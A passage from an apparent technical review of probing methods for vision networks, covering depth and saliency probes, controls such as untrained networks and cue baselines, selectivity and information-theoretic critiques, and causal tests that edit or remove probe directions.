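In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the error dropped suddenly around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling until the end. The architecture partly explains the timing in Depth Anything 3. Its layers can't exchange information between pictures before layer 9, so the earlier ones could not have computed how the views relate. In DUSt3R, by contrast, F was already readable in the early blocks of the decoder and became slightly less so near the end. Bratulić and colleagues speculate that this is because DUSt3R has separate output stages for the two pictures.

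Matching points between the two pictures may help the networks compute F. In VGGT, many attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) in layers 10 to 16 gave the most weight to the patch in the other picture that showed the same point. This matching began shortly before F became readable. Disabling a few of these heads made the estimated camera positions useless, while disabling random heads in early or late layers had little effect.

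VGGT's early layers tended to match parts of the same type, such as one chair leg with another, even if it was the wrong leg. In later layers, these matches became weaker and matches between views of the same physical point became stronger. The best layer for matching points therefore depends on which kind of match the researcher wants.

These results suggest that whether a property becomes harder to read in the late layers depends on how it relates to the network's output. A classifier outputs a category, and edges and depth become harder to read towards the end. VGGT outputs camera positions, and the relation between the views becomes easier to read. The diffusion transformers also fit this pattern. Meng and colleagues found that the clean picture became steadily easier to read through the layers, even as matching object parts became harder.

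### Object detectors

An object detector outputs a category and a box for every object in a picture. A DETR-type detector represents each potential object with a separate vector, usually of 256 numbers, and computes the category and box from it. In *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*, Kim, Samplawski and Marlin (2026) tested whether these vectors also contain the object's distance. The vectors are not tied to places on a grid, unlike a vision transformer's activations, so the probe makes one prediction per object.

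The size of a bounding box is a cue to distance, because a car twice as far away looks half as wide. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the four numbers of DETR's predicted box as a control. The table gives the average depth error in metres for cars in synthetic driving scenes and for many kinds of objects in the NYU photographs.

| Probe input | Probe | Driving scenes | Indoor photographs |
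|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Linear | 4.27 | 0.87 |
| Box | MLP | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| Object vector | Linear | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| Object vector | MLP | 0.54 | 0.51 |

In the driving scenes, an MLP on the box alone predicts depth about as well as a linear probe on the object vector. Distance is roughly inversely proportional to apparent size, a relationship that an MLP can approximate and a linear probe can't. Much of the depth information that the linear probe reads from the vector could therefore be box size, encoded in a form that a linear probe can use. But an MLP on the object vector has 47% less error than an MLP on the box in the driving scenes and 34% less indoors, so the vector must also contain other cues. One of them may be the type of object, since box size is a better guide to distance when it is clear whether the object is a cup or a sofa.

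Kim and colleagues also found that DETR with an MLP probe estimated depth more accurately than Depth Anything 2, a dedicated depth estimator, which had errors of 1.49 metres in the driving scenes and 0.61 metres indoors. The comparison favours DETR because its probe had been trained on each collection and Depth Anything 2 had not. With its own trained MLP, Depth Anything 2 did better on both, with errors of 0.50 and 0.36 metres.

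In a second experiment, probes predicted each object's 3D position in real driving scenes from KITTI, where the median distance to an object was 25.3 metres. Averaged over the three coordinates, the error was 0.50 metres for DETR and 0.30 metres for MonoDETR, a related network trained on 3D boxes. Most of the difference comes from distance, for which the errors were 1.03 and 0.64 metres. DETR's result is still good for a detector trained only on 2D boxes and category labels.

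Two detectors designed for speed, RT-DETR v2 and LW-DETR, did worse than the other three at predicting depth in the driving scenes and position in KITTI. Kim and colleagues suggest that these detectors' reduced capacity makes them less able to encode depth cues. The best layer for depth also varied between detectors. In some, an earlier decoder layer gave slightly lower errors than the last one, so the final layer isn't always the best to probe, even when every vector stands for a single object.

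## What a high probe score does and does not show

The box control for object detectors showed how much of a good depth score a simple cue can explain. For probes on grids of activations, a good depth score could similarly come from the architecture, the position of each patch, cues such as colour, or memorisation by the probe, and each possibility needs its own control.

### Untrained networks

A random-weight control repeats the probing experiment on an untrained copy of the network. Random layers still pass on much of their input in scrambled form, and a probe can learn to use it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained MLP probes to identify words' parts of speech from the activations of GPT-2, a language model. Probing an untrained copy of GPT-2 still gave 48% accuracy, compared with 13% for always guessing the most common part of speech.

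In the untrained copy of Stable Diffusion, the probe on the best layer at the last step reached a Dice score of 0.30 for saliency and an RMSE of 0.95 for depth. Probes on the trained network's decoder layers averaged 0.85 and 0.47. A Dice score of 0.30 indicates almost no information about where the object is, because marking every pixel as object would give the same score if objects typically cover 18% of the picture.

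This control may have been too easy to beat, though. Chen and colleagues don't state what the untrained copy received as input. If it received the trained network's latents, its input at step 15 was a nearly clean picture, and its failure shows that random layers don't make depth readable. But if it ran through all 15 steps by itself, its latent never came to resemble the labelled picture, because an untrained U-Net can't remove noise. The probes on the VAE are a stricter comparison for the last step, since they worked from a clean latent. They reached 0.71 for saliency and 0.84 for depth. The U-Net's lead in saliency is 0.14 over the VAE, compared with 0.55 over the untrained copy, while its lead in depth remains large.

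The architecture contributed more in the vision transformer that Sanghavi probed. On the untrained copy, the edge probe's average precision was 0.392 before the first block and about 0.60 from layer 3 onwards. Random ranking would score 0.34 and the trained network reached 0.833, so the untrained network achieved about half of the trained network's lead over random ranking. Sanghavi counts only the remaining gap of 0.23 as learned. The untrained network's score probably rises after the first block because an edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels that can go from dark to light or from light to dark, and no weighted sum of pixels is high for both. The nonlinear functions inside the blocks can turn such differences into numbers that a linear probe can use, even if the weights are random.

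If a depth probe scores higher on a trained network than on its untrained copy, training has made depth easier to predict from the network's activations. The probe may still be relying on something other than depth. Training could have improved how the network represents blur, or floors and ceilings, and the probe could use either to predict depth.

### Position in the picture

In indoor photographs, the bottom of the picture usually shows nearby floor, and the top shows something farther away. A probe given only each patch's location could therefore predict depth better than one that always predicts the average.

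This probably explains why a probe could partly read depth from Sanghavi's untrained transformer. The probe's best error was about 0.107, or 1.07 metres, and Sanghavi thinks this likely reflects the position vectors. They are random in an untrained network, but each patch still has a different one. There are 196 position vectors and the probe has 768 weights, so in principle it can learn a separate typical depth for each place in the picture.

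The trained network's best error, 87.5 centimetres, is 18% lower than the untrained copy's best, though the paper gives the improvement as 23%. After three blocks, however, its error was still 1.08 metres, no better than the untrained copy's best. That score alone does not show that the early blocks had begun to compute depth, because position could explain it equally well.

A U-Net has no position vectors, but its activations still contain information about position. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, recorded activations from three versions of Stable Diffusion for 500 photographs with a little noise added. They trained a linear probe to predict a vector's row and column from that vector alone. In version 1.5, the probe was over 90% accurate from the third encoder block to the second decoder block. The task is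 easier in these blocks because they have fewer rows and columns, but the probe still did better there when Loos and Linhardt made the task equally coarse for every block. They do not establish the cause, which may be padding, the filler values that convolutions use beyond the border of the grid.

They also found that vectors in the four corners resemble each other more than the picture's content warrants. To separate location from content, they compared vectors for the same parts of a photograph, once with the photograph cropped so that those parts lay at its border, and once with the surroundings kept and the outer vectors discarded afterwards. In several layers, the corner vectors were more alike in the cropped version. The results for the rest of the border were inconclusive.

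The second decoder block is also where Zhan and colleagues found depth easiest to read and where Chen and colleagues' depth probes did well. A probe there can use the patch's coordinates as well as information about the scene.

A probe that used only position would produce the same map for every picture, so it could not trace a person's limbs in one picture and the legs of a chair in the next. Position therefore can't be the main explanation for the saliency masks. It also can't easily explain why the scores rose so steeply over the first five steps, because the patches' locations don't change from step to step. Depth maps are smoother than masks and more alike from picture to picture, so position could account for more of their score. Chen and colleagues report no baseline that would show how much. A simple one would be the RMSE from using the average depth map of the 246 training pictures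 as the prediction for all 371 test pictures.

### Colour, edges and other cues

*RegimeVGGT* (You, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the effect of several simple cues at once. The researchers wanted to find out which of the 24 layers of VGGT, the scene-reconstruction network, could be simplified to save time. They trained a linear probe with a penalty on large weights to predict depth from the activations, then trained the same kind of probe on just six numbers per patch: its row, column, red, green and blue values, and edge strength according to the Sobel filter, a standard measure of local contrast.

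Their score is R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. With d as the label, d̂ as the prediction and d̄ as the average label, it is

R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σ(d − d̄)².

The adjusted score for layer ℓ is

R²_resid(ℓ) = R²_full(ℓ) − R²_ctrl,

where R²_full comes from the activations and R²_ctrl from the six numbers. If the activations account for 80% of the variation in depth and the cues for 30%, the adjusted score is 0.5. In VGGT, the adjusted scores for depth, surface orientation and 3D position rose mainly in layers 11 to 18. Finding depth there is no surprise, because VGGT's training teaches it to output 3D structure. The same subtraction would be more informative for a network without such training.

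The adjusted score can be too low. Suppose the activations account for 50% of the variation, the cues for 30%, and a probe with both inputs for 70%. The adjusted score is then 0.2, although the activations add 0.4 to what the cues already explain. Subtracting R²_ctrl from the combined probe's score would give the right figure.

It can also be too high, because it removes only the listed cues, and only as far as a linear probe can use them. Distance along a floor doesn't increase linearly with height in the picture, so a linear control misses part of what position could explain. The list also omits blur, which matters for Stable Diffusion because the model often puts a sharp object in front of a blurred background.

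For a generated picture, the control predictor should receive cues from the finished picture. The activations at step 5 may already indicate that a region will come out blurred, and a control based on the noisy picture at that step would miss this.

But removing every cue that correlates with depth would go too far, because a network can only compute depth from such cues. Cue controls are most useful for checking whether one or two crude cues account for the probe's entire score. Pictures in which a cue is misleading, such as a close-up of a blurred object, would be an even better test if their depth labels are correct.

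Another problem is that You and colleagues pooled the patches from all frames before splitting them into training and test sets, so neighbouring patches of the same wall could end up in both. A probe could then score well by memorising the wall. Their separate scores for scenes left out of training don't have this weakness.

### Probes that memorise

Even a test set of entirely new examples doesn't rule out memorisation if parts of the examples recur, as words do. A probe that has learned that "dog" is a noun will usually label "dog" correctly in a new sentence, even if the network has computed nothing about the sentence's grammar.

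Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. Their real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech labels to each word. For the control task, they drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help with these labels. A probe has to identify the word and remember its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results, in percent, for activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language network:

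| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was as accurate as the linear probe on the real task, but it learned random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off some inputs during training, left selectivity at about 4. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large MLP did slightly better on the random labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

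Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify there.

Image patches rarely repeat exactly, so a control task for images needs something other than words to assign random labels to. One option is to give each cell of the 16 × 16 grid a random depth that stays the same in every picture, which would measure how well a probe can memorise locations. Another is to give each type of object a random depth. Chen and colleagues ran the random-weight control but no control task. Their depth probes had at most 1,280 weights and were tested on new pictures, so they could memorise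 little beyond typical locations and perhaps a few common kinds of object.

#### An objection to selectivity

Selectivity rests on the assumption that accuracy on the control task comes entirely from the probe. Li and colleagues found evidence against this when they compared ordinary probes with prompting, which trains no separate classifier. Prompting places a series of learned vectors before the sentence and takes the answer from GPT-2's own output. The table gives accuracies in percent for part-of-speech labels.

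| Method | Trained, real task | Trained, control task | Selectivity | Untrained, real task | Untrained, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

On the untrained network, prompting barely beats always giving the most common label, so it learns very little by itself. Yet it has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which should mean that it memorises the most. The control-task accuracy of all three methods also falls when the network is untrained, so it must depend on the activations as well as the probe, presumably because training makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to.

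This makes selectivity most useful for comparing probes on the same activations. When the layers or networks differ, a difference in selectivity could come from accuracy on either the real task or the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still recommends reporting control tasks. It also recommends using the simplest adequate probe, comparing it with a probe on random activations, and repeating the experiment with different random seeds and data splits.

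### Information and ease of reading

Even if a probe passes every control, there is an argument that its score doesn't show that the network has gained any information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a property T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

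H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone has seen the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe can only give a lower limit,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q is the probe's average cross-entropy loss on new data. For example, if 20% of pixels belong to the main object, H(T) is 0.72 bits per pixel. A probe with a loss of 0.30 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.42 bits about the mask. A better probe raises this limit, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best one available, however complex. On their view, it makes no difference whether the probe has "learned the task" or the activations encode the property.

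This view has an awkward consequence. For any function c, the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio had already applied to probes, gives

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)).

Each layer is computed from the input, so it cannot contain more information about depth than the input does. If different inputs always give different activations, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption for language networks, it cannot contain less either. A perfect probe would then get the same score on every layer and on the raw input. Hewitt and Liang had earlier argued, similarly, that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

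The argument is especially strong for Stable Diffusion. Let y be the prompt and z the starting latent. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, they determine the finished picture x = G(y, z), and MiDaS then determines its depth map d = M(x). The activations at step s are also a function of y and z, so

I(d; h_s) ≤ I(d; y, z) = H(d).

Chen and colleagues' results show that the layout became easy to read during the first five steps. The results can't mean that information about the layout came into existence during those steps, because the study used a linear multistep sampler, which normally adds no noise.

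With a sampler that adds fresh noise, early activations don't completely determine the picture. A researcher could save the latent at step 5, finish the run several times with different noise, and compare the layouts. If they all agreed, the layout would have been settled by step 5, whether or not a probe could decode it. This would directly test when the layout is settled, which a probe's score can't do.

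#### Measuring ease

One reply to the information argument is that researchers care about how easy the information is to read. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable aim but point out that it needs a definition, as their own measurements illustrate. They estimated how much more information about parts of speech is in multilingual BERT, a language network, than in fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. The inequality rules out a negative difference, but their estimate for Turkish was −0.13 bits because, with limited training data, the fastText vectors were easier for the probes to use.

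Xu and colleagues had proposed a definition the same year in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). It measures the information that a restricted set of predictors V can use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with X. The difference between them is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and R² if V is suitably restricted. The paper gives the example of an intercepted, encrypted message, which contains full information about the enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Decrypting the message makes the plans readable without adding information in the ordinary sense.

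Processing can therefore increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) states that, in many cases, I_V(Φ(X) → Y) ≥ I_V(X → Y) for a transformation Φ. For example, an activation x might encode depth as its absolute value, taking the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. A linear probe on x gets an R² of 0, but if the next layer computes |x|, a linear probe on the result gets an R² of 1. The mutual information with depth is 1 bit in both layers.

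Other measures account for how difficult a probe is to learn. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total depends partly on how hard it is to find a good probe, so a probe that needs thousands of examples scores worse than an equally accurate one that needs fifty. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the amount of training data, and its measure doesn't obey the data processing inequality either. The depth probe in *DAG* was nearly as accurate with 100 labelled photographs as with 1,000, so by these standards it is better evidence of readable depth than its final accuracy alone suggests.

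How easily a probe can read a property from activations depends on the kind of probe and the amount of training data. The claim that Stable Diffusion's layout is readable by step 5 holds for linear probes at single locations, trained on 246 pictures. A larger probe, or the same one trained on 10,000 pictures, might well read it earlier.

### Low scores

A low score also depends on the probe. Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from a low score that a property is "not encoded". Depth may be absent from the activations, but it may also be present in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, or spread across several locations when the probe takes only one at a time as input.

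The VAE is a clear example of depth that is present but hard for a linear probe to read. The DPT decoder's higher score on MAE, the masked autoencoder, suggests that some of the depth information is spread across patches. El Banani and colleagues' conclusion that a smaller MAE's activations "do not encode depth" is therefore stronger than their evidence supports, since they showed only that one type of decoder, trained on one collection, could not recover much depth information.

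A few unusual vectors can also lower a score. Loos and Linhardt inspected the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by hand and found that about a quarter of the photographs contained at least one group of abnormally long vectors, mostly in 2 × 2 squares. These groups stood out in the second and third decoder blocks, and their positions varied with the photograph, noise level and version of the model, so a probe can't learn to ignore a fixed location. The prediction of a probe without an offset scales with the length of the vector, so a vector three times as long as its neighbours and pointing in the same direction would get three times their depth value.

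Loos and Linhardt warn that this could harm depth estimation but do not measure the effect. They also suggest that the long vectors may store information about the whole picture. If so, a probe that predicts separately at each location would miss that information almost everywhere.

Before interpreting a low score, a researcher can check that the probe works by training it to predict something the activations are known to contain, such as row and column in the lower blocks of Stable Diffusion. If the probe fails at those too, the problem is probably in the training or the recording of the activations. If it succeeds, the researcher can then try more training data and a larger probe, and also run the larger probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe still can't predict the original property, that property is more likely to be absent, but a different probe might still succeed.

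We can be certain that a layer lacks some information only if that information never reached it. Stable Diffusion's text encoder receives the prompt but not the starting latent, so its activations can't contain layout details that vary between pictures generated from the same prompt. DINOv2 processes each video frame separately, so the vectors it computes for a frame can't contain the camera's movement.

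## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A high probe score doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe reads, so Chen and colleagues also edited Stable Diffusion's activations during generation. They tried to move the main object in a picture while keeping the prompt and the starting latent the same.

### Moving an object through the probe

For each of the 371 test pictures, the procedure for saliency was as follows:

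1. Shift TRACER's mask of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels to the left or right and by 90 to 120 pixels up or down, choosing the distances and directions at random.
2. Start generating again from the same prompt and starting latent.
3. At each of the first five denoising steps, pause at each self-attention layer in the U-Net's decoder before the layer passes on its output.
4. Freeze the probe for that layer and step, and adjust the activations by gradient descent until the probe outputs the shifted mask.
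5. Replace the original activations with the adjusted ones and resume the run.
6. After step 5, let the remaining ten steps run without edits and decode the picture.
7. Run TRACER on the new picture and compute the Dice score between its mask and the shifted one.

The adjustment in the fourth step uses the same loss as the probe's training, but now the weights stay fixed and the gradient changes the activations:

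g = ∂L(p(h), d′) / ∂h, h ← h − η·g

In this formula, h stands for the layer's activations, p(h) for the probe's output, d′ for the shifted mask, L for the cross-entropy loss and η for the step size. At a single location, ignoring the enlargement to 512 × 512 pixels, the gradient of a linear probe is

g = (p − y)·(w_obj − w_bg),

where p is the probability the probe gives to "object", and y is 1 if the shifted mask marks the location as object and 0 if it doesn't.

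Suppose a location has activations (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe's object weights minus its background weights are (0.5, −0.2, −0.6). The object score is then 0.9 higher than the background score, so the object probability p is 0.71. If the shifted mask labels this location as background, the gradient is 0.71 times the weight difference, or (0.36, −0.14, −0.43). One update with a step size of 1 changes the activations to (1.64, −0.86, 0.93) and lowers p to 0.61. After two more updates, the background score is higher, so the probe labels this location as background.

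For depth, Chen and colleagues shifted the whole depth map in the same way and filled the gap with the values at its edge. They used the Huber loss and edited all 16 self-attention layers, but only at the first three steps.

With five random shifts per picture, each experiment produced 1,855 edited pictures. The median Dice score between the shifted mask and the mask of the new picture was 0.69. Without an edit, it was still 0.46 because a large object overlaps its own shifted mask. For depth, the median RMSE was 0.63 with the edit and 1.02 without it.

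On unedited pictures, the probes at step 5 matched TRACER's masks with an average Dice score of only 0.84, so the match would not have been perfect even if the U-Net had drawn exactly what the probes read. With 0.84 as a rough ceiling, the saliency edits achieved about 60% of the possible improvement.

### Why a few early steps were enough

In a preliminary study, Chen and colleagues varied the number of edited steps. Editing five steps was enough to move the object, and editing more made almost no difference. For depth, three steps were enough.

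Each edit changes the U-Net's noise estimate, which changes the latent passed to the next step. After a few edited steps, the latent probably contains the new layout, so the U-Net continues from it without further edits. Chen and colleagues found that late edits could not effectively move the object, probably because the latent already contains the old layout by then and few steps remain to redraw it. The saliency mask is still easy to read at the last step, so a property can be readable even when changing it no longer has much effect on the layout.

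The saliency edits changed nine layers at five steps, or 45 grids of activations, and the depth edits changed 16 layers at three steps, or 48 grids. The total amount of editing was about the same, so the difference in steps doesn't show that the network settles depth earlier than saliency. The probe scores suggest that depth settles later.

### What else the edit may have changed

Damage to the activations can't explain these results by itself. The shifts were random, and damage alone wouldn't be expected to put the main object in the chosen place. The edits must have carried information about location into the picture. But the probe supplied the direction of each edit, and that direction may represent more than "object" or "near".

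The saliency probe could rely partly on sharpness, because main objects are usually in focus. The edit would then make the new location sharp as well as salient, and the U-Net might place the object there because of the sharpness. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes gave some weight to other features even in a set-up designed to favour learning only the intended one.

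Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. They copied an object's depth map to a second place in the label, then made the copy steadily more distant. A second object appeared in the picture and moved away from the viewer. In some pictures it also became blurred, though the depth label did not specify blur. The U-Net may have blurred the object because it treated it as distant, or the depth probe's direction may include blur. In another picture the distant object became smaller, but this is weaker evidence because Chen and colleagues had shrunk it in the label to keep the perspective correct. They made these labels by hand and report no scores for them.

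#### Activations outside their normal range

An edit can also push the activations into a state that never occurs in ordinary runs. Suppose one activation equals depth but no later layer uses it, while a second is always 0 in ordinary runs, though a nonzero value would change the picture. A probe that gives both a weight of 1 reads depth perfectly, because the second adds nothing. To raise the probe's output from 1 to 3, gradient descent changes the activations from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The second activation then changes the picture, even though the network never uses the first. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion of this kind in experiments that edit a single direction.

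Chen and colleagues' use of Adam adds to this concern. Adam divides the gradient of each number by a running estimate of that gradient's size. With a linear probe, the gradients of all channels at a location grow and shrink together, so after the division every channel moves by nearly the same amount, including channels to which the probe gives almost no weight.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary and edited activations for three other common editing methods. All three shifted the activations away from their natural distribution. The shift can be harmless if later layers ignore the abnormal part, but it can also activate pathways that are inactive in ordinary runs, and the output may then seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. Grant and colleagues stress that a shift alone doesn't make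 a result wrong.

#### Controls that would help

Chen and colleagues report only one baseline, the comparison with no edit. Several others would narrow down the explanation:

| Control | What it would test | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Whether the original picture already matches the shifted label | Yes |
| Edits of the same size and in the same places, but in a random direction | Whether any disturbance at a location attracts the object | No |
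| Comparison of edited activations with those from ordinary runs | Whether the edit leaves the normal range | No |
| Probes for sharpness, colour and object type before and after the edit | Whether the edit changes other properties | No |
| Activations copied from a run that put the object in the new place | Whether natural activations have the same effect | No |
| Labels for the new pictures from people or a different network | Whether errors shared by the probe and its labelling network affect the score | No |

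The random direction is the most important of these controls. It should have the same spatial pattern as the real edit, because noise spread evenly over the picture could not move an object to a chosen place, and the real edit would outperform it too easily.

Research on language models has turned some of these checks into scores. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures an edit's completeness (how fully it changes the target property) and selectivity (how well it preserves other properties). This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of memorisation. The paper combines the two scores using their harmonic mean, so an edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 gets only 0.45. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures selectivity by comparing the probabilities a validation probe gives to another property before and after the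 edit.

Belinkov describes a 2018 study that used a probe for subject-verb agreement to edit a language model. The edit improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test agreement and had only a small effect on its predictions in general, which suggests that the edit was fairly specific. An equivalent test for Stable Diffusion would measure whether the edited pictures still match their prompts and look as realistic as before.

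Chen and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the edited activations can control the layout, but weaker evidence that Stable Diffusion normally controls the layout through the directions the probes found.

### Removing the direction that a probe reads

Sanghavi also tested the depth probes on the vision transformer by intervention, but in a way that makes the main result circular. If w is a probe's weight vector and ŵ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the direction's contribution can be removed from each activation vector h:

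h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Sanghavi then ran the same probe on h′ and, as a control, repeated the removal with ten random directions. The table gives the average depth error in metres.

| Layer | Original | Probe's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.127 | 2.850 | 1.228 |
| 5 | 0.875 | 2.291 | 0.874 |
| 6 | 0.878 | 1.305 | 0.892 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.601 | 0.874 |
| 12 | 0.992 | 2.331 | 0.992 |

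Removing the probe's direction raised the error by 49 to 165% across all 13 layers. The paper presents this as confirmation that depth is concentrated in one direction.

But the error had to rise, whatever the transformer does with depth. The probe predicts d̂ = w·h + b, where b is its offset. After the removal, its prediction is

w·h′ + b = w·h − (h·ŵ)(w·ŵ) + b.

Since w = ‖w‖ŵ, the product w·ŵ equals ‖w‖, and (h·ŵ)‖w‖ equals w·h. The first two terms cancel, leaving only b. The probe now predicts the same depth, b, for every patch of every photograph, regardless of the activations. Its error is the average distance between b and the labels.

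This also explains the differences between layers. All the layers have the same labels, so the errors after removal can differ only because the probes have different offsets, and the offset at layer 6 happened to be closer to a typical depth. Sanghavi suggests that the small rise at layer 6 may mean that depth is spread over several directions there, but the offset already explains it.

#### The paper's answers to the objection

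The random directions can't rule out circularity, though the paper raises that possibility and claims they do. A random direction in 768 dimensions is typically nearly perpendicular to w, with an overlap of about 1/√768, or 4%, so removing it usually has little effect on a linear probe, whether or not the network uses what the probe reads. The paper reports an effect below 1%, but its figures show a rise of 9% at layer 0 and almost 2% at layer 6.

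Its other answer is that the error rose smoothly when Sanghavi removed the direction gradually, whereas an arbitrary direction would have produced erratic changes. If the experiment removes a fraction α, the prediction becomes

(1 − α)·w·h + b.

This moves in a straight line from the original prediction to b for any w. The average error is therefore always a smooth or gently kinked curve with no jumps, so its shape can't show whether the network uses a direction.

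The paper acknowledges in its list of limitations that the experiment shows the direction is important for the probe, not that the transformer uses depth for classification, and that a fully causal claim would require intervening on the classification scores. Removing the direction at layer 12, the last block, raised the depth error by 135%, even though the patch vectors leaving that block have no effect on a standard ViT-B/16's answer.

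The result doesn't show that depth lies in a single direction either. Suppose one activation equals depth plus brightness and another equals brightness alone. A probe can read depth by subtracting the second from the first. Removing that direction leaves the sum of the two activations, which is depth plus twice the brightness. If depth and brightness are independent and brightness has half the standard deviation of depth, a new linear probe on the sum still explains half the variation in depth. Sanghavi would have had to train a new probe after the removal to find out how much depth information remained.

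#### Patching the depth direction

Sanghavi's second test lets the transformer continue its computation. For 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths, the experiment replaced the depth component of one photograph's activations at layer L with that of the other:

h′ = h_A − (h_A·ŵ_L)ŵ_L + (h_B·ŵ_L)ŵ_L

The other components stayed the same. Depth probes at later layers then measured how far the prediction had moved from photograph A towards photograph B. At layer L, the effect is 1 by construction.

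| Edited layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 |

This test adds information because the transformer's own blocks run between the edit and the measurement. The edit at layer 8 still had 76% of its effect after one more block, so later activations partly depend on the edited component. Sanghavi thinks the effect declines because each block partly recomputes depth from the rest of the vector, which still describes photograph A.

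The decline could also come from a change in the direction that encodes depth, without any recomputation. If the later blocks leave an edit δ unchanged in the running sum, the prediction at layer T changes by w_T·δ, which is small if the probe at layer T reads a different direction from the one at layer L. The paper doesn't report the angles between the probes' directions, which would help to separate the two explanations.

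The claim that layer 8 has the longest reach is also weak, because four layers after the edit, the effect was almost as large for layer 5 (0.166) as for layer 8 (0.181). The effect is also still measured by a probe's prediction. An edit can change the depth predictions at later layers without affecting the object category, which is the only thing this transformer was trained to output.

### Zhou and colleagues' subspaces

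Zhou and colleagues ran a related test on DINOv2, iBOT and MAE, using a linear probe with many outputs, such as one score for each of 256 depth ranges. They split its weight matrix W by singular value decomposition, which writes it as

W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how strongly the probe responds to them. Zhou and colleagues kept only the part of each activation vector z that lies along the first k directions, V_k, and ran the original frozen probe on it. They also tested k random directions and what remains of z after removing the part along V_k.

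With 32 of the 4,096 possible directions, MAE kept more than 98% of its linear probe's score. DINOv2 needed at least 64 to come close to its full score. On the random directions and the remainder, the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell below 0.18 for all three networks.

The low scores are circular in the same way as Sanghavi's. For the remainder, the probe computes

W(z − V_kV_kᵀz) = (W − W_k)z,

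where W_k is the part of W made from its k strongest directions. The test thus removes the probe's largest weights and finds that it works badly. If k includes every direction that W uses, the result is exactly zero for any network. Random directions fail for a similar reason: 64 of them out of 4,096 preserve on average only 1.6% of the probe's original output. A new probe trained on the remainder or on the random directions might still read depth well.

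The high scores with few directions show that 32 or 64 weighted sums are enough for nearly the same depth predictions. But they are weak evidence of how many directions the network itself uses for depth. A probe needs only one direction to output a single depth value, but it needs more to choose among 256 depth ranges. DINOv2's probe may need more directions because the network contains richer depth information, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, or just because a more accurate probe has to choose more sharply between ranges.

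They also repeated the training from three random starting points. The first 16 directions were very similar each time (above 0.93 for DINOv2, where 1 would be a perfect match), so the strongest directions don't depend much on the starting point. Their conclusions are about how the networks encode depth. The test can't show whether the networks use that depth information, because no network layers run after the edit.

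### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) also removed what probes read, but then measured how well the network did its own task. They removed grammatical properties from the activations just before the word-prediction layer of BERT, a language model trained to predict words.

They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe could do little better than guessing the most common label. BERT's final layer then predicted words from the altered activations. If its accuracy fell, the removed information might have been useful to BERT.

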